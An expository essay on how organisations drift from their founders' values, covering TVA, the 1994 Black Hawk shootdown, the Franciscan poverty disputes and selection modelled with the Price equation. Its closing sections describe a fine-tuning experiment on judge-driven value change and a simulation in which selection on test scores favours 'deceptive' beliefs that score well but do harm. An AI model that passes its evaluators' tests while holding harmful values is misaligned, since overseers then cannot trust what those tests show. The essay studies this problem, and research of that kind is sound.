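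Critics have also questioned Selznick's explanation. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner complained in 1955 that Selznick dwelt on the pressures that defeat democratic aims and neglected those that help to realise them. A reader of Selznick can indeed conclude that any organisation with ideals will lose them if it has to deal with neighbours, a far broader claim than one case could support. Colignon's *Power Plays* (SUNY Press), a reanalysis of the same history, explains the outcome through political conflict during the New Deal, networks of policy-makers and "ruthless domination". If that is right, TVA's change of course owed less to the general needs of organisations than to who won specific political fights, and different winners might have kept the original policy.

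The founders also may not have agreed on a policy. Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* describes disagreements about the agency's scope and purpose that were serious enough to endanger its existence. One of the three founding directors, Harcourt Morgan, was a former university president and agricultural scientist who favoured working through the colleges from the start. The farm programme hardly drifted from his intentions. The case for value drift is stronger if the programme is compared with Roosevelt's wider purposes for the agency, since passing over the poorest farmers and working against public conservation fit those purposes badly.

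### The shootdown over northern Iraq

Local adaptation can also lead a group to defeat its founders' purpose while everyone in it still holds that purpose. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi Mi-24 "Hind" helicopters. The fighters and the Black Hawks belonged to the same operation, which protected the Kurdish population, and an Air Force AWACS radar plane was on duty to track aircraft in the area.

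Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour who had been a victim of friendly fire, studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). After almost two years, official investigators had not identified any one culprit. Snook examined individual, group and organisational explanations, then proposed one that connected them.

The operation's written orders required fighters to sweep the zone before any other friendly aircraft entered, and assigned a separate radio frequency and identification code for use inside it. In practice, the helicopter crews often went in ahead of the fighters and kept the frequency and code they used outside. Their job was different from the fighter pilots' because they flew daily missions to visit Kurdish villages, according to an account from the Air Commando Association. Controllers on the AWACS had come to treat helicopters as largely outside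 their responsibility. On the day, according to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the F-15 pilots' tasking order had no detailed information about the helicopter flight, the controller did not pass any on, and the pilots did not know that friendly helicopters were in the area.

Snook called the process behind this *practical drift*, the gradual separation of local practice from written procedure. Planners wrote rules for days when the units' work would interlock. On most days it didn't, so each unit found that some rules took time and achieved nothing, and stopped following them. New arrivals learned the unit's practice from the people already there. But each unit still assumed that the others followed the written rules. This did no harm until the units' work did interlock and each relied on precautions that the others had dropped.

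Some invented figures show why each unit's choice could look reasonable. Suppose three independent checks, each run by a different unit, protect a helicopter from a missile, and each check fails one time in a hundred. All three will fail once in a million encounters. A unit that relaxes its check until it fails half the time, and believes the other two are intact, will think it has raised the risk to one in 20,000. If all three units reason this way, the true risk is one in eight.

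The process resembles guided variation, since the units learned what worked and passed it on. But it isn't value drift by the definitions used here, because no unit had to stop caring whether the helicopters returned safely. Nor is it random drift, since the crews changed their practices for reasons. Snook seems to have had some doubt about the word "drift", as he headed part of his conclusion "On Practical Drift: Or Is It Sailing?" Each unit steered sensibly by its own results, which were the only ones it could see.

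Houses could make the same mistake. The desert house might stop sending word ahead of each traveller because the city house always has someone at the gate, while the city house might stop watching the gate because the desert house always sends word. If a traveller then went missing between them, nobody would look for him, although every member of both houses would have searched at once if they had known.

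Snook had an unusually full official record from which to reconstruct how harmless-looking departures from orders might combine, but one shootdown can't show how dangerous such departures usually are. He chose the case because it ended in disaster. The same habits had produced no shootdown on earlier days, and other operations may have departed just as far from their orders without making the news. Because investigators looked for departures after the deaths, they were likely to find some whether or not these had contributed. A simpler account would put more weight on the two pilots, who flew past the helicopters and misidentified them. The other departures would have done no harm that day if the pilots had recognised the helicopters as Black Hawks.

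Leveson, Allen and Storey analysed the same shootdown with a different model, in which accidents result from inadequate control over safety at each level of a system. The two accounts agree on much of what happened but suggest different remedies. If practical drift occurs naturally in any unit doing practical work, planners should write rules that still protect people even when units bend them. If drift goes only as far as supervisors allow, supervisors should find out what units actually do and correct it. Snook's evidence fits either view, because in Iraq the units departed from the rules and nobody above them stopped them.

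### Taking the condition away

One can tell an adaptation from a change of values by removing the local condition and seeing whether members give up the practice. If a house changed its hours for travelers who crossed the desert at night, it should change back once new wells along the road let people cross by day. If it doesn't, something other than the travelers' needs must explain the hours it keeps.

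If the house keeps the old hours, changed values are only one possible explanation. The members may not have heard the news, as with the lamp above the empty road. They may have rebuilt the kitchen around the old hours and be unable to afford to rebuild it again, and an offer to pay for the work would help to show whether this is the reason. Or the practice may have gained a second use that the founders would have welcomed, as when the house's own well now waters an orchard that feeds the guests. If the members know the facts, could change at no cost and have no such use for the practice, but still refuse to give it up, they have probably come to value it for itself.

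Who resists the change also helps distinguish between causes. If goal displacement is the cause, the strongest objections should come from the members with the longest training in the practice. If recruitment is the cause, they should come from people who joined after the practice began, while older members should mind little. Where the house is serving an ally, the test must also remove its need for that ally. If the clan moves away and the house at once admits the rival clan's travellers, it was turning them away only to keep the clan's support. If it keeps turning them away, it has adopted the clan's aim as its own.

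TVA later became much more secure, so in principle it could have returned to its earlier conservation policies. In 1965 Selznick conjectured that the early compromise had left it with a lasting weakness in conservation. Barnes reported that after forty years it was the largest buyer of strip-mined coal, which fits the conjecture. But the coal produced cheap electricity, which was among the agency's original purposes. A fairer test would be to examine what happened to the farm programme and the reservoir land once the power companies were no longer a threat.

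Many local conditions, probably including the desert, are permanent. In that case one can move the people instead, as in the original thought experiment, and see which practices they keep. If a franchise outlet adapted its format early on, the company could send its manager to run a shop in the kind of town the original format was designed for. What she changes or keeps in the first week will probably reflect habit, because she will need a few months to learn the new town.

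## How working solutions harden into doctrine

*Hardening* is the process by which a practical solution becomes doctrine as people come to think it right in itself. This may have happened at the desert house if it keeps its night hours after the travellers have started crossing by day.

The sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann gave a classic account of the process in *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966). They begin with two people who have no customs in common. Each notices what the other does regularly and starts to count on it, until the two have routines. These are easy to change, because the people who devised them remember why and can agree to stop. Their children, who had no part in devising the routines, meet them as a fixed part of the world, and "There we go again" becomes "this is how these things are done". The parents also come to see the routines as more solid,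 because they have to present them that way.

When children ask why a practice exists, the parents who started it can answer from memory. Later teachers can't, so they supply their own reasons, which Berger and Luckmann call *legitimation*. These reasons may begin as proverbs and grow into theories maintained by specialists, and they may have nothing to do with the original purpose. In the desert house, the first members open the door at dawn because that is when people arrive. Their successors do it because the house always has. A generation later, novices learn that rising in the dark trains the soul. When a traveller arrives at noon, the door is shut, and the members can explain at length why it should be.

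### What keeps a practice in place

Members often copy practices they don't understand, and they are often right to. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes Amazonian communities that process bitter cassava over several days to remove its cyanide. A cook who skipped the steps that seemed pointless could still remove the bitter taste, and might notice no harm for years. Similarly, a novice who finds the door barred at midnight can't tell whether the precaution still matters or stopped mattering a century ago, and testing it could get someone killed.

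People also invest in a practice. English spelling is an example. In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), MacNeil and Sherif trace it to Norman-French scribes who wrote English words by French conventions. A phonetic system would be easier for beginners, but everyone who can already read would have to learn again. The investment can also be emotional, as with the officials whose training led them to value rules for their own sake. *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* notes that Selznick and his colleagues called this kind of process "institutionalization", in which an organisation becomes infused with values often quite different from its original purpose.

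Finally, communities punish dissent. Berger and Luckmann expect penalties to become necessary with the second generation, since people are less likely to stick to an arrangement they had no say in. Penalties also hide disagreement. If most members privately think the night hours are pointless but expect trouble for admitting it, each of them will think the rest of the house believes in the practice.

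### Planted norms in the laboratory

In 1961 Jacobs and Campbell published an experiment on how long a practice can last when newcomers learn it only from the example of older members. They used the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who judged it without interference said it moved about four inches. Jacobs and Campbell put one to three confederates into groups of two to four people and had the confederates call out 15 or 16 inches. After each round of judgements they replaced one member with a newcomer, until no confederates remained.

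The exaggerated estimates persisted for several rounds after the confederates had left, so people who had never met a confederate were passing on the confederates' influence. But the estimates fell sharply towards four inches in every version of the experiment, and adding confederates made little clear difference. Jacobs and Campbell attributed the decline partly to each newcomer guessing a little lower than the people he learned from. This is the same gradual adjustment as in guided variation, here towards what the newcomer saw for himself.

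MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted norm had been too implausible to last. It was about four times what people estimated on their own and allowed only an inch of variation, whereas their own estimates ranged over about seven inches. They repeated the experiment with groups of four male high-school students and two wider norms, 9 to 15 inches and 15 to 21 inches. Each student made thirty judgements a round. Groups without confederates settled at a median of about 4.5 inches.

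| Round | Newcomer's estimates within 9–15 inch norm | Group median (inches) | Newcomer's estimates within 15–21 inch norm | Group median (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last with a confederate | 95% | 12.0 | 69% | 16.5 |
| First without | 93% | 11.2 | 55% | 16.5 |
| Fourth without | 70% | 9.5 | 5% | 7.7 |
| Eighth without | 25% | 7.5 | 0% | 6.0 |

Judging by the first and last medians, the excess over 4.5 inches halved about every six rounds under the moderate norm and in under three rounds under the extreme one. A group's membership turned over completely every four rounds, so half of the moderate norm's effect remained after about one and a half turnovers. These figures are rough because MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups under each condition.

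A norm need not decay if newcomers have no better alternative. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which three people, without conferring, each had to choose a number so that their numbers added up to a target. Some groups began with a complicated procedure for choosing and others with an easy one. Groups dropped the complicated procedures by the fourth generation but kept the easy ones through all eleven, although other procedures would have been just as easy.

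In *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, Zucker (1977) returned to the light experiment and varied what participants believed about the confederate they were learning from. In one condition he was just another participant. In a second, he and the participant both belonged to a model organisation, and in a third he also held the office of "light operator" in it. The more official the setting, the more weight his estimates carried. Successive participants gave more uniform answers, maintained them better over time and were more resistant to a later attempt to change them. In a 1987 review, Zucker identified two marks of an institutionalised practice: people treat it as an external fact, and it belongs to a formal structure that does not depend on particular individuals. An office has the second property by design, because somebody else becomes light operator when the current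 one leaves.

These results suggest that how long a planted norm lasts depends heavily on what newcomers can check for themselves. Anyone who looks at the light can compare their own impression with the group's, but a novice who is told that silence pleases God has no comparable way to check. A doctrine of that kind could therefore last far longer than an estimate of inches. MacNeil and Sherif warn that their students had little stake in the answer, while political and religious attitudes can persist for generations after they stop suiting conditions. But a house shouldn't expect an office to protect a practice that its members feel as a burden every day. Practices probably harden most easily when they burden members little, or when the burden falls on someone else, such as the traveller at noon.

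### The Franciscans and the ban on glosses

Francis of Assisi tried to prevent reinterpretation by forbidding it. His Rule, which Pope Honorius III confirmed in 1223, barred his friars from receiving money "either personally or through an intermediary" and from making any house, place or thing their own. In *The Testament of St Francis* (1226), shortly before his death, he ordered them to add nothing to the Testament and to read it alongside the Rule at every chapter, or formal meeting. He also forbade them to ask the papal court for letters or to gloss either text by saying how to understand it.

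Within four years the friars had asked the pope how to understand it. The historian Felice Accrocca, whose article Devery condenses in *A detailed summary of Quo elongati*, attributes this mainly to growth. By then the order had thousands of members, and many lived in houses that needed upkeep, whereas earlier friars had lived in huts made of mats. In London the friars lived modestly but still spent so much that their provincial minister threw the accounts on the floor and slapped himself in the face. But according to a later chronicle, the head of the order carried the Rule about in his hands, insisting that it was clear and that all could keep it to the letter.

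In *Quo elongati* (1230), Gregory IX ruled that Francis's Testament did not bind the friars, because Francis had issued it without the consent of the brothers, especially the ministers who governed them, and because he had no authority over a successor who was his equal. Gregory, a friend of Francis who had helped with the Rule, claimed to know his intentions. He also ruled that friars who needed to buy something could direct a donor to an agent, who would pay for it. He reasoned that the agent acted for the donor or the seller, so the friars were not receiving money through an intermediary. The friars could own nothing, individually or in common, but they could use books and equipment.

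Everyone involved could still see that this was a way round a practical difficulty. The justifications came over the next two decades. John of La Rochelle, a Paris master who died in 1245, preached that the friars had the highest degree of poverty because they owned nothing, while other religious orders owned things in common. Then Thomas of Celano, in a life of Francis whose oldest version dates from 1247, had the saint say that friars own nothing but cannot live without the use of houses. Accrocca accepts that part of this speech came from Francis's companions, but thinks it risky to credit Francis with the distinction between ownership and use. The distinction looks like Gregory's, and if so, friars could now read the pope's solution as the founder's own words.

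In *Exiit qui seminat* (1279), Nicholas III developed the distinction between ownership and use into a full legal theory. He listed five relations a person can have to a thing: ownership, possession, usufruct (a right to use another's property and take what it yields), a right of use, and "simple use of fact", the act of using it. A friar who eats bread needs only the last. The Roman Church would own the friars' books and movable goods, while a donor would own his money, and could take it back, until an agent spent it. Nicholas also held that Christ had taught the renunciation of all ownership by word and example. He left Francis's Testament, which had banned glosses, without binding force. His own ruling was a gloss on Francis's Rule, and he forbade anyone to gloss it, except to explain its wording, on pain of excommunication.

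The protection did not last long. John XXII opened *Quia nonnunquam* (1322) by arguing that a lawmaker may revoke canons, including those of his predecessors, when experience shows them to be harmful. That December he gave up papal ownership of most of what the friars used. In November 1323, *Cum inter nonnullos* made it heresy to insist that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing, even in common.

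According to their opponent, Pope John XXII, in *Quia quorundam* (1324), some Franciscan friars argued that once a pope has defined a matter of faith or morals, no successor may reopen it. John answered that using a thing without any right to it is unjust, so it can hardly be a form of perfection. He added that an order can't have "simple use" because it is an imaginary person and can't perform acts, so earlier popes who granted it the use of things must have meant a legal right. Francis had forbidden his friars to ask for papal letters, but a century later his followers were defending one as unalterable.

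John punished friars on more than one side of the argument. Before he acted against the order as a whole, he acted against the Spirituals, who wanted friars to live in much stricter poverty. According to the encyclopedia article *John XXII, Pope*, twenty-five of them went before the inquisition, which sent four to the stake. He later deposed the order's minister general, Michael of Cesena, who had defended the official theory of poverty.

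How much of this was value drift is debatable. Nicholas pointed out that the Rule lets friars have breviaries and clothing, so Francis can't have wanted them to give up using things. That seems right, and the order could adopt many legal devices while keeping to its purpose of living without property. The use of agents is harder to defend, because Francis had specifically ruled out intermediaries. Nicholas also acknowledged that Francis had apparently meant friars to wear no more than two tunics unless they needed to, then allowed superiors to permit more. The theory of poverty had become more absolute while daily practice became easier, so a friar who judged his order by its theory might not have noticed any drift.

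### The ratchet argument

The Franciscan case suggests a general argument about how small changes could carry a population a long way from its founders:

1. Circumstances sometimes push a community's practice a short distance from what its founders did.
2. If the new practice lasts long enough, it hardens into doctrine.
3. When the circumstances pass, the community therefore doesn't go back.
4. The next push starts from the new position.

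So departures accumulate, even if each was reasonable and conditions always return to what the founders knew.

Suppose a house goes through forty crises, each of which moves its practice one step, and one step in ten hardens before the crisis ends. Without hardening, the house would end up back where it began. If every crisis pushes the same way, hardening leaves it four steps away on average. If the directions are random, some steps cancel out and the typical distance is only two. The argument is therefore much stronger for pressures with a constant direction, such as the need for money, than for a mixture of unrelated troubles.

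Members who think their present practice is sacred may still depart from it in the next crisis, even though they stubbornly resist going back to an earlier one. A plausible reason is that necessity can force a change, but its end does not force a reversal. In the famine year, the lack of grain forced the house to cut its beds, but a good harvest only allowed it to bring them back. Where the pressure is milder, hardening may well prevent new departures too.

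Reform movements are a more serious problem, since their members claim to do what the argument rules out. The first Cistercians left an established abbey to follow the sixth-century Rule of St Benedict more strictly. Among the Franciscans, the Observants began a return to stricter poverty in 1368. The Capuchins began another in the 1520s, and in their constitutions of 1536 they accepted Francis's Testament, three centuries after Gregory had set it aside, so a hardened practice can evidently soften again.

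This limits the argument without refuting it. Suppose each hardened step has a 2 per cent chance of reversal between one crisis and the next. A house under constant pressure in one direction will then stop drifting, on average, about five steps from its starting point, where reversals balance new departures. Reform can therefore contain drift if it is frequent enough, but its frequency is hard to measure from historical records. Successful reformers are easier to trace because they left orders behind them. The Spirituals, who wanted much the same return fifty years before the Observants, faced the inquisition.

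Reformers also tend to restore less than they claim. The Cistercians relied on lay brothers for much of their farm work, which Benedict's Rule did not provide for. Their abbots visited daughter houses to enforce uniformity, but the order still needed reforms of its own later. Much of the return to the founders' rules came from reformers starting new houses or branches, while many members of the old ones carried on as before. All these reformers also had a text to consult. Somebody who wants to restore the founders' rule about the door can look it up, but nobody recorded the bandits who were the reason for it. The ratchet is therefore likely to hold best for the reasons behind a rule.

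### When hardening preserves the founders' ideas

The founders' own practices may also harden into doctrine, if they become fixed before local conditions can change them. The American political scientist Louis Hartz argued in *The Founding of New Societies* (1964) that something like this happened to the societies European settlers founded overseas. He described each as a "fragment" of Europe, founded by people who brought only part of its range of political ideas. French Canada and Latin America were feudal fragments, the United States a liberal one and Australia a radical one.

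Hartz thought that ideologies in Europe developed through conflict with one another. Liberals fought the feudal order, and socialism grew out of that conflict. Settlers who left the feudal order also left the conflict, so their liberalism faced no opposition to push it to change. Without a rival, people stopped thinking of it as one ideology among several and began to treat it as the national way of life. This is close to what happens with Berger and Luckmann's second generation, but on the scale of a country. It also involves a founder effect, since the ideology that became fixed was the one the settlers happened to bring.

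Canada was an awkward case for Hartz's theory. In 1966 the political scientist Gad Horowitz used Hartz's framework to argue that English Canada had a significant conservative, or "tory", element, which helped explain why socialism became a real force there and not in the United States. He also questioned when a fragment's ideology becomes fixed. If later immigrants can still add ideas, the founding explains less, and a theorist who can choose the date in hindsight can make the theory fit almost any history.

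Rogers Smith made a different criticism in 1993, arguing that American politics had never been uniformly liberal because doctrines of racial and sexual hierarchy had shaped its laws and institutions alongside liberal ones. On this view, Hartz mistook one of several founding traditions for the whole. It is also hard to tell whether inherited ideas or surroundings mattered more, because there are only a handful of societies to compare. Plentiful land could have kept American settlers attached to individual property even if their ancestors had brought other ideas.

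Hartz's mechanism is still plausible for smaller communities, where it is easier to see what the founders brought and whom they left behind. A daughter house in a remote valley may keep the rule as its founding party learned it, while the mother house argues with its neighbours and revises its version. If the two versions differ, the mother house may be the one that changed.

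## Selection among versions

*Selection among versions* is change in a population's average values that occurs because some versions survive, recruit or found new communities more than others. It can move a population away from what the founders intended even if every daughter house stays loyal to what its parent house taught it. A house that keeps the founders' rule perfectly does little to preserve it in the wider population if it never founds another house.

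### Three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for natural selection in 1970, and Arthur (2026) restates them in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in these respects. For the houses, this means that versions of the rule differ, daughter houses tend to inherit their parent's version, and the version affects *fitness*. A version's fitness is the expected number of successor houses that a house with that version leaves, including itself if it survives.

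All three conditions are necessary. If daughter houses chose their doctrine by lot, a parent's success would not affect what the next generation taught. If a house's version had no effect on its fitness, random drift could still change each version's share, but selection could not.

Because a surviving house counts as its own successor, a version can increase its share just by lasting. Arthur argues that selection needs only differences in persistence, not reproduction, and gives the example of Pando, a grove of quaking aspen that has persisted for thousands of years by cloning itself. A version can also spread by imitation. *Explaining the Prevalence, Scaling and Variance of Urban Phenomena* (2016) describes a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich in which people copy the most successful person they can find, and fitness is the probability of being the one they copy. A rich house that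 charges for beds could have high fitness in this sense without founding any daughter houses, if poorer houses copied its fees.

Houses may also learn from several others at once. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) handles this by weighting each source by its influence, but notes that influence is often hard to measure. The calculations below assume one parent per house.

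### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that divides any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to change during copying. The derivation assigns each house a score z, which is 1 if the house keeps the founders' rule and 0 if it has relaxed it. The average score z̄ is the share of strict houses. Each house leaves w successors, and the average of w across houses is w̄. The average score of a house's successors differs from its own by Δz.

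The next generation's average counts each house once for every successor it leaves. Writing E for an average over the present houses, the new average is

z̄′ = E[w(z + Δz)] / w̄

Subtracting the old average gives

z̄′ − z̄ = (E[wz] − w̄z̄) / w̄ + E[wΔz] / w̄

The expression in brackets is the covariance of w and z, so

z̄′ − z̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E[wΔz] / w̄

The covariance term measures selection. It is negative if strict houses tend to leave fewer successors than relaxed ones. The other term measures change between parents and successors, and it gives more weight to houses with more successors. As *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) points out, a parent that reproduces little contributes little to this term, however badly it transmits.

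Suppose 80 of 100 houses keep the rule and 20 have relaxed it. Strict houses leave 1.0 successors on average and relaxed houses leave 1.5, perhaps because fees pay for better roofs. Five per cent of the strict houses' successors relax the rule, and relaxed houses never return to it.

| Version | Houses now | Successors per house | Strict successors | Relaxed successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 1.0 | 76 | 4 |
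| Relaxed | 20 | 1.5 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 1.1 | 76 | 34 |

The strict share falls from 0.80 to 76/110, or 0.691. With perfect copying it would have fallen to 80/110, or 0.727, so selection accounts for 0.073 of the drop. The four successors that relaxed account for the other 0.036. The equation gives the same figures. The covariance is 0.80 − 1.1 × 0.80 = −0.08, which is −0.073 when divided by 1.1, and the copying term is 0.80 × (−0.05) / 1.1 = −0.036.

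Two-thirds of the movement in this example therefore happened without any house changing its rule. Of the 34 relaxed houses in the new generation, only four had relaxed the rule themselves, and the other 30 had inherited their policy. A historian who asked every house that had relaxed the rule why it did so would learn about only those four.

The equation is true of any population, so it can't identify causes. If avalanches happened to destroy more strict houses than relaxed ones, this random drift would appear in the selection term. The copying term also mixes causes. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022), which applies the equation to the rules of online communities, labels everything outside the selection term "stochastic". That label fits a scribe's accidental errors, but not the changes made by novices who all find it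 rude to refuse a gift, because they all push the rule in the same direction.

### When the founders' version survives

The strict share fell in one generation, but whether it keeps falling depends on the fitness of the two versions and the rate of leakage between them. Suppose strict houses leave a successors on average, relaxed houses leave b, and a fraction u of strict houses' successors relax. In each generation the number of strict houses changes by a factor of a(1 − u). The number of relaxed houses changes by a factor of b and also grows through new arrivals from strict parents. Strict houses can therefore keep a lasting share only if

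a(1 − u) > b

At equilibrium, strict houses must grow exactly as fast as the whole population. If r is the relaxed share, the population grows by a factor of a − r(a − b). Setting this equal to a(1 − u) gives

r = au / (a − b)

If strict houses have a fitness of 1.0, relaxed houses have a fitness of 0.8, and u is 0.05, the condition holds, since 0.95 is more than 0.8. But r is 0.05/0.2, so a quarter of houses are still relaxed at equilibrium. Strict houses keep producing relaxed ones as selection removes them. The table gives the equilibrium share for other values when strict fitness is 1.0.

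| Fitness of relaxed houses | 1% of successors relax | 5% relax | 10% relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the founders' rule is the fitter one, but it still dies out when one in twenty copies is wrong, because a small fitness advantage can't make up for even moderately careless copying.

The earlier example fails the condition by a wide margin, as 0.95 is less than 1.5. After ten generations only 3 per cent of houses are strict, but that is still about 48 out of some 1,600, because the relaxed version spread mainly by growing faster and not by displacing strict houses. If the mountains had room for only 100 houses, the same share would be about three. Founders who care mainly about what their own tradition does might not mind being a small minority in a large movement, but those who want every traveller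 to find free shelter would mind a great deal.

The version with the most successors need not win. Suppose houses with an elaborate rule leave an average of 1.3 successors each, but 30 per cent of those successors garble the rule so badly that they soon fail. Houses with a plain rule leave only 1.0 successors each, but only 2 per cent fail in this way. The number of houses with the elaborate rule is then multiplied by 0.91 each generation, and the number with the plain rule by 0.98. Both groups shrink, but the plain rule gains share because its group shrinks more slowly. Biologists call a related effect "survival of the flattest", after the shape of the graph of fitness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reports that experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect.

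### Why accurate copying does not protect the founders

Founders can preserve their version by reducing u if that version is the fitter one. If relaxed houses are fitter, the condition fails even when u is zero, because those houses then copy their rule perfectly too. In the example, perfect copying from now on would leave 6.5 per cent of houses strict after ten generations instead of 3 per cent, but the share would still approach zero.

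Less accurate copying can even leave a larger share of houses strict, because accurate copying preserves whatever is already multiplying. Suppose the strict version has a fitness of 1.0 and the other version 1.5. If 5 per cent of each version's successors switch to the other by mistake, the strict share settles at about 13 per cent. If 20 per cent switch, it settles at 37 per cent. This does not justify careless copying, since many of these houses would be strict by accident and would owe nothing to the founders' teaching.

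Perfect copying would preserve the founders' doctrine if it began before any relaxed house existed, but nearly perfect copying only delays the change. Suppose a very large population starts out entirely strict, with the same fitnesses as before, and copying errors only turn strict houses into relaxed ones. At an error rate of 1 per cent, relaxed houses become the majority after about ten generations. Cutting the rate to one in ten thousand delays this to about the twenty-first generation. The delay could be much longer in a small population, where such a rare error might not happen for centuries.

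Accurate copying also allows selection to build things that no single change could produce. Arthur illustrates this with a combination lock of 23 letters. Opening it by trying a random combination every second would take about 10²⁵ years, but keeping each correct letter as it turned up would reduce that to about ten minutes. If correct letters are lost faster than a certain rate, called the *error threshold*, the search becomes effectively random again.

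One house might start charging for beds. Its daughter houses keep the fee, and one of them adds a better room for guests who pay more. A house founded from that one keeps both and sends an agent to the village to attract merchants. Each step spreads because it brings in money, and the result is a chain of inns that nobody planned. If daughter houses had copied their parent houses less accurately, the fee might have disappeared before anyone thought of the better room.

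### Selection within houses and between them

So far we have treated each house as having a single policy, but its members also differ in what they pass on. Selection can therefore act among the members of a house as well as among houses, sometimes in opposite directions. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) gives a form of the Price equation for a population divided into groups, with separate terms for selection between groups, selection within groups and transmission.

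An order could have two houses of twenty members each. In the house at the high pass, 80 per cent of members are devoted to travellers and go out in the snow to look for them. In the house at the low pass, 20 per cent are. The other members stay by the fire and spend more time with the novices, so each of them trains four novices for every three that a devoted member trains. Selection among members therefore reduces the share of devoted members in both houses, from 80 to 75 per cent at the high pass and from 20 to about 16 per cent at the low one.

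But the high house has saved many lives, and grateful families send it thirty novices, while the low house attracts only ten. Of these forty novices, about 24 become devoted. The devoted share of the population has risen from 50 to 60 per cent, even though it fell in each house, because selection between houses added 15 points and selection within them removed only about 5.

This can continue indefinitely only if the houses keep differing. If members moved freely between the two until both had the same mix, the better reputation of one would no longer favour devotion, and only the advantage of staying by the fire would remain. Small founding parties help keep houses different. If half of all members are devoted and parties form at random, the standard deviation of the devoted share is 14 percentage points in parties of twelve and 22 in parties of five.

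Biologists have long disputed how often selection between groups outweighs selection within them, partly because individuals usually die and reproduce faster than groups do, and migrants make groups more alike. Selection between groups may matter more in human communities, since newcomers often adopt local customs and so preserve the differences. Still, this example depends on the assumption that devotion makes a house multiply. In the earlier example, fees made houses multiply, and selection between houses favoured those that had abandoned the founders' rule.

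### Selection on signs of loyalty

Founders could try to choose which houses multiply, for example by having visitors tour the houses and decide which may found daughter houses. Selection would favour loyalty if the visitors could recognise it, but in practice they have to judge by a sign, such as how brightly the lamp burns.

Suppose 60 of 100 houses are loyal to the founders' purpose, and 40 of those have bright lamps while 20 have dim ones. Of the 40 disloyal houses, 10 have bright lamps and 30 have dim ones. The visitors allow only houses with bright lamps to found daughter houses, and the others die out. The loyal share rises from 60 to 80 per cent, but the share of disloyal houses with bright lamps also doubles, from 10 to 20 per cent. Because all the remaining houses have bright lamps, the visitors can no longer tell the disloyal ones from the rest.

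The visitors may then start to reward the brightest lamps. A disloyal house spends nothing on travellers, so it can buy more oil. If this gives it 1.2 successors for every one a loyal house leaves, and every daughter copies its parent, the share of loyal houses falls from 80 to 39 per cent in ten generations, while the lamps become brighter than ever. Brightness was a useful sign at first because loyal houses tended to have brighter lamps, but selecting for it removed that connection and then reversed it.

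### An experiment with a judge

*Value Dynamics*, a five-week project for a course by the AI safety organisation BlueDot, tested whether initial measurements could predict how a selector's choices would change a value. The project first fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have a tendency either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, each model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The project then measured the tendency again on new prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

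The forecast multiplied two quantities: *spread*, the standard deviation of the six answers' scores on the value, and *agreement*, the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. The product should be close to the difference between the average score of the answers the judge keeps and the average for all six. If either quantity is zero, the judge's choices should not shift the average. The product is another form of the covariance in the Price equation. Animal breeders would also multiply by a factor for how selective the judge is, but that factor is roughly one when the judge keeps the best two of six and scores follow a bell curve.

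Across 367 rounds, the product accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in what the judge kept. In 340 rounds, predicting that the model's next score would equal the average score of the kept answers gave a mean error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change. Forecasts of a whole run from its first round were less accurate, with a mean error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for predicting no change. Most of the change came in the first few rounds. Because the experiment was designed to produce change, predicting no change is an easy baseline to beat, so the error of 0.118 is more informative than the gap between the two errors.

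Two interventions, each tested in a single experiment, also had the expected effect. In one, the model's answers had become too similar for the judge's choices to make a difference, and adding answers from the original model made the value start changing again. In the other, replacing the judge with one that always preferred the safest answer reversed a strong preference for risk.

The main source of error was that agreement changed during a run, because training altered the answers the judge compared. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, this moved some models up the scale and others down. Visitors who judge houses by their lamps face the same difficulty, because the lamps may track loyalty in this generation but not in the next.

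The project tested two tendencies in two model families, over short runs. For insecure code, it scored the models' descriptions of their coding habits, not code they wrote. It selected among answers within a single line of descent, whereas separate houses can multiply side by side. The results support using the Price equation to forecast a few rounds of selection when the experimenter can measure the value directly, which founders usually can't do.

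### Tests that miss true value

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated selectors who can't measure what they care about. The simulated "models" are only collections of beliefs. Each belief has a test score, which determines how much it helps a model reproduce, and a true value, which doesn't affect reproduction. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but has a negative true value.

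When test score and true value were unrelated, a quarter of possible beliefs were deceptive, but they averaged 35 per cent of beliefs at the end of the runs. Selection had removed beliefs that scored badly, whether or not they were good, so deceptive ones made up a larger share of the rest. When the test measured true value perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. At a correlation of 0.8, about one belief in ten was deceptive at the start, and the number that became permanent varied from run to run.

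Eicher also drew beliefs from three clusters: good beliefs that score well, roughly neutral ones, and harmful ones that score well. When the harmful cluster supplied a tenth of the beliefs, deceptive beliefs still ended up at 32 per cent. Part of that increase may come from how deceptive beliefs were counted, because the other two clusters can also contain beliefs that score well and do harm.

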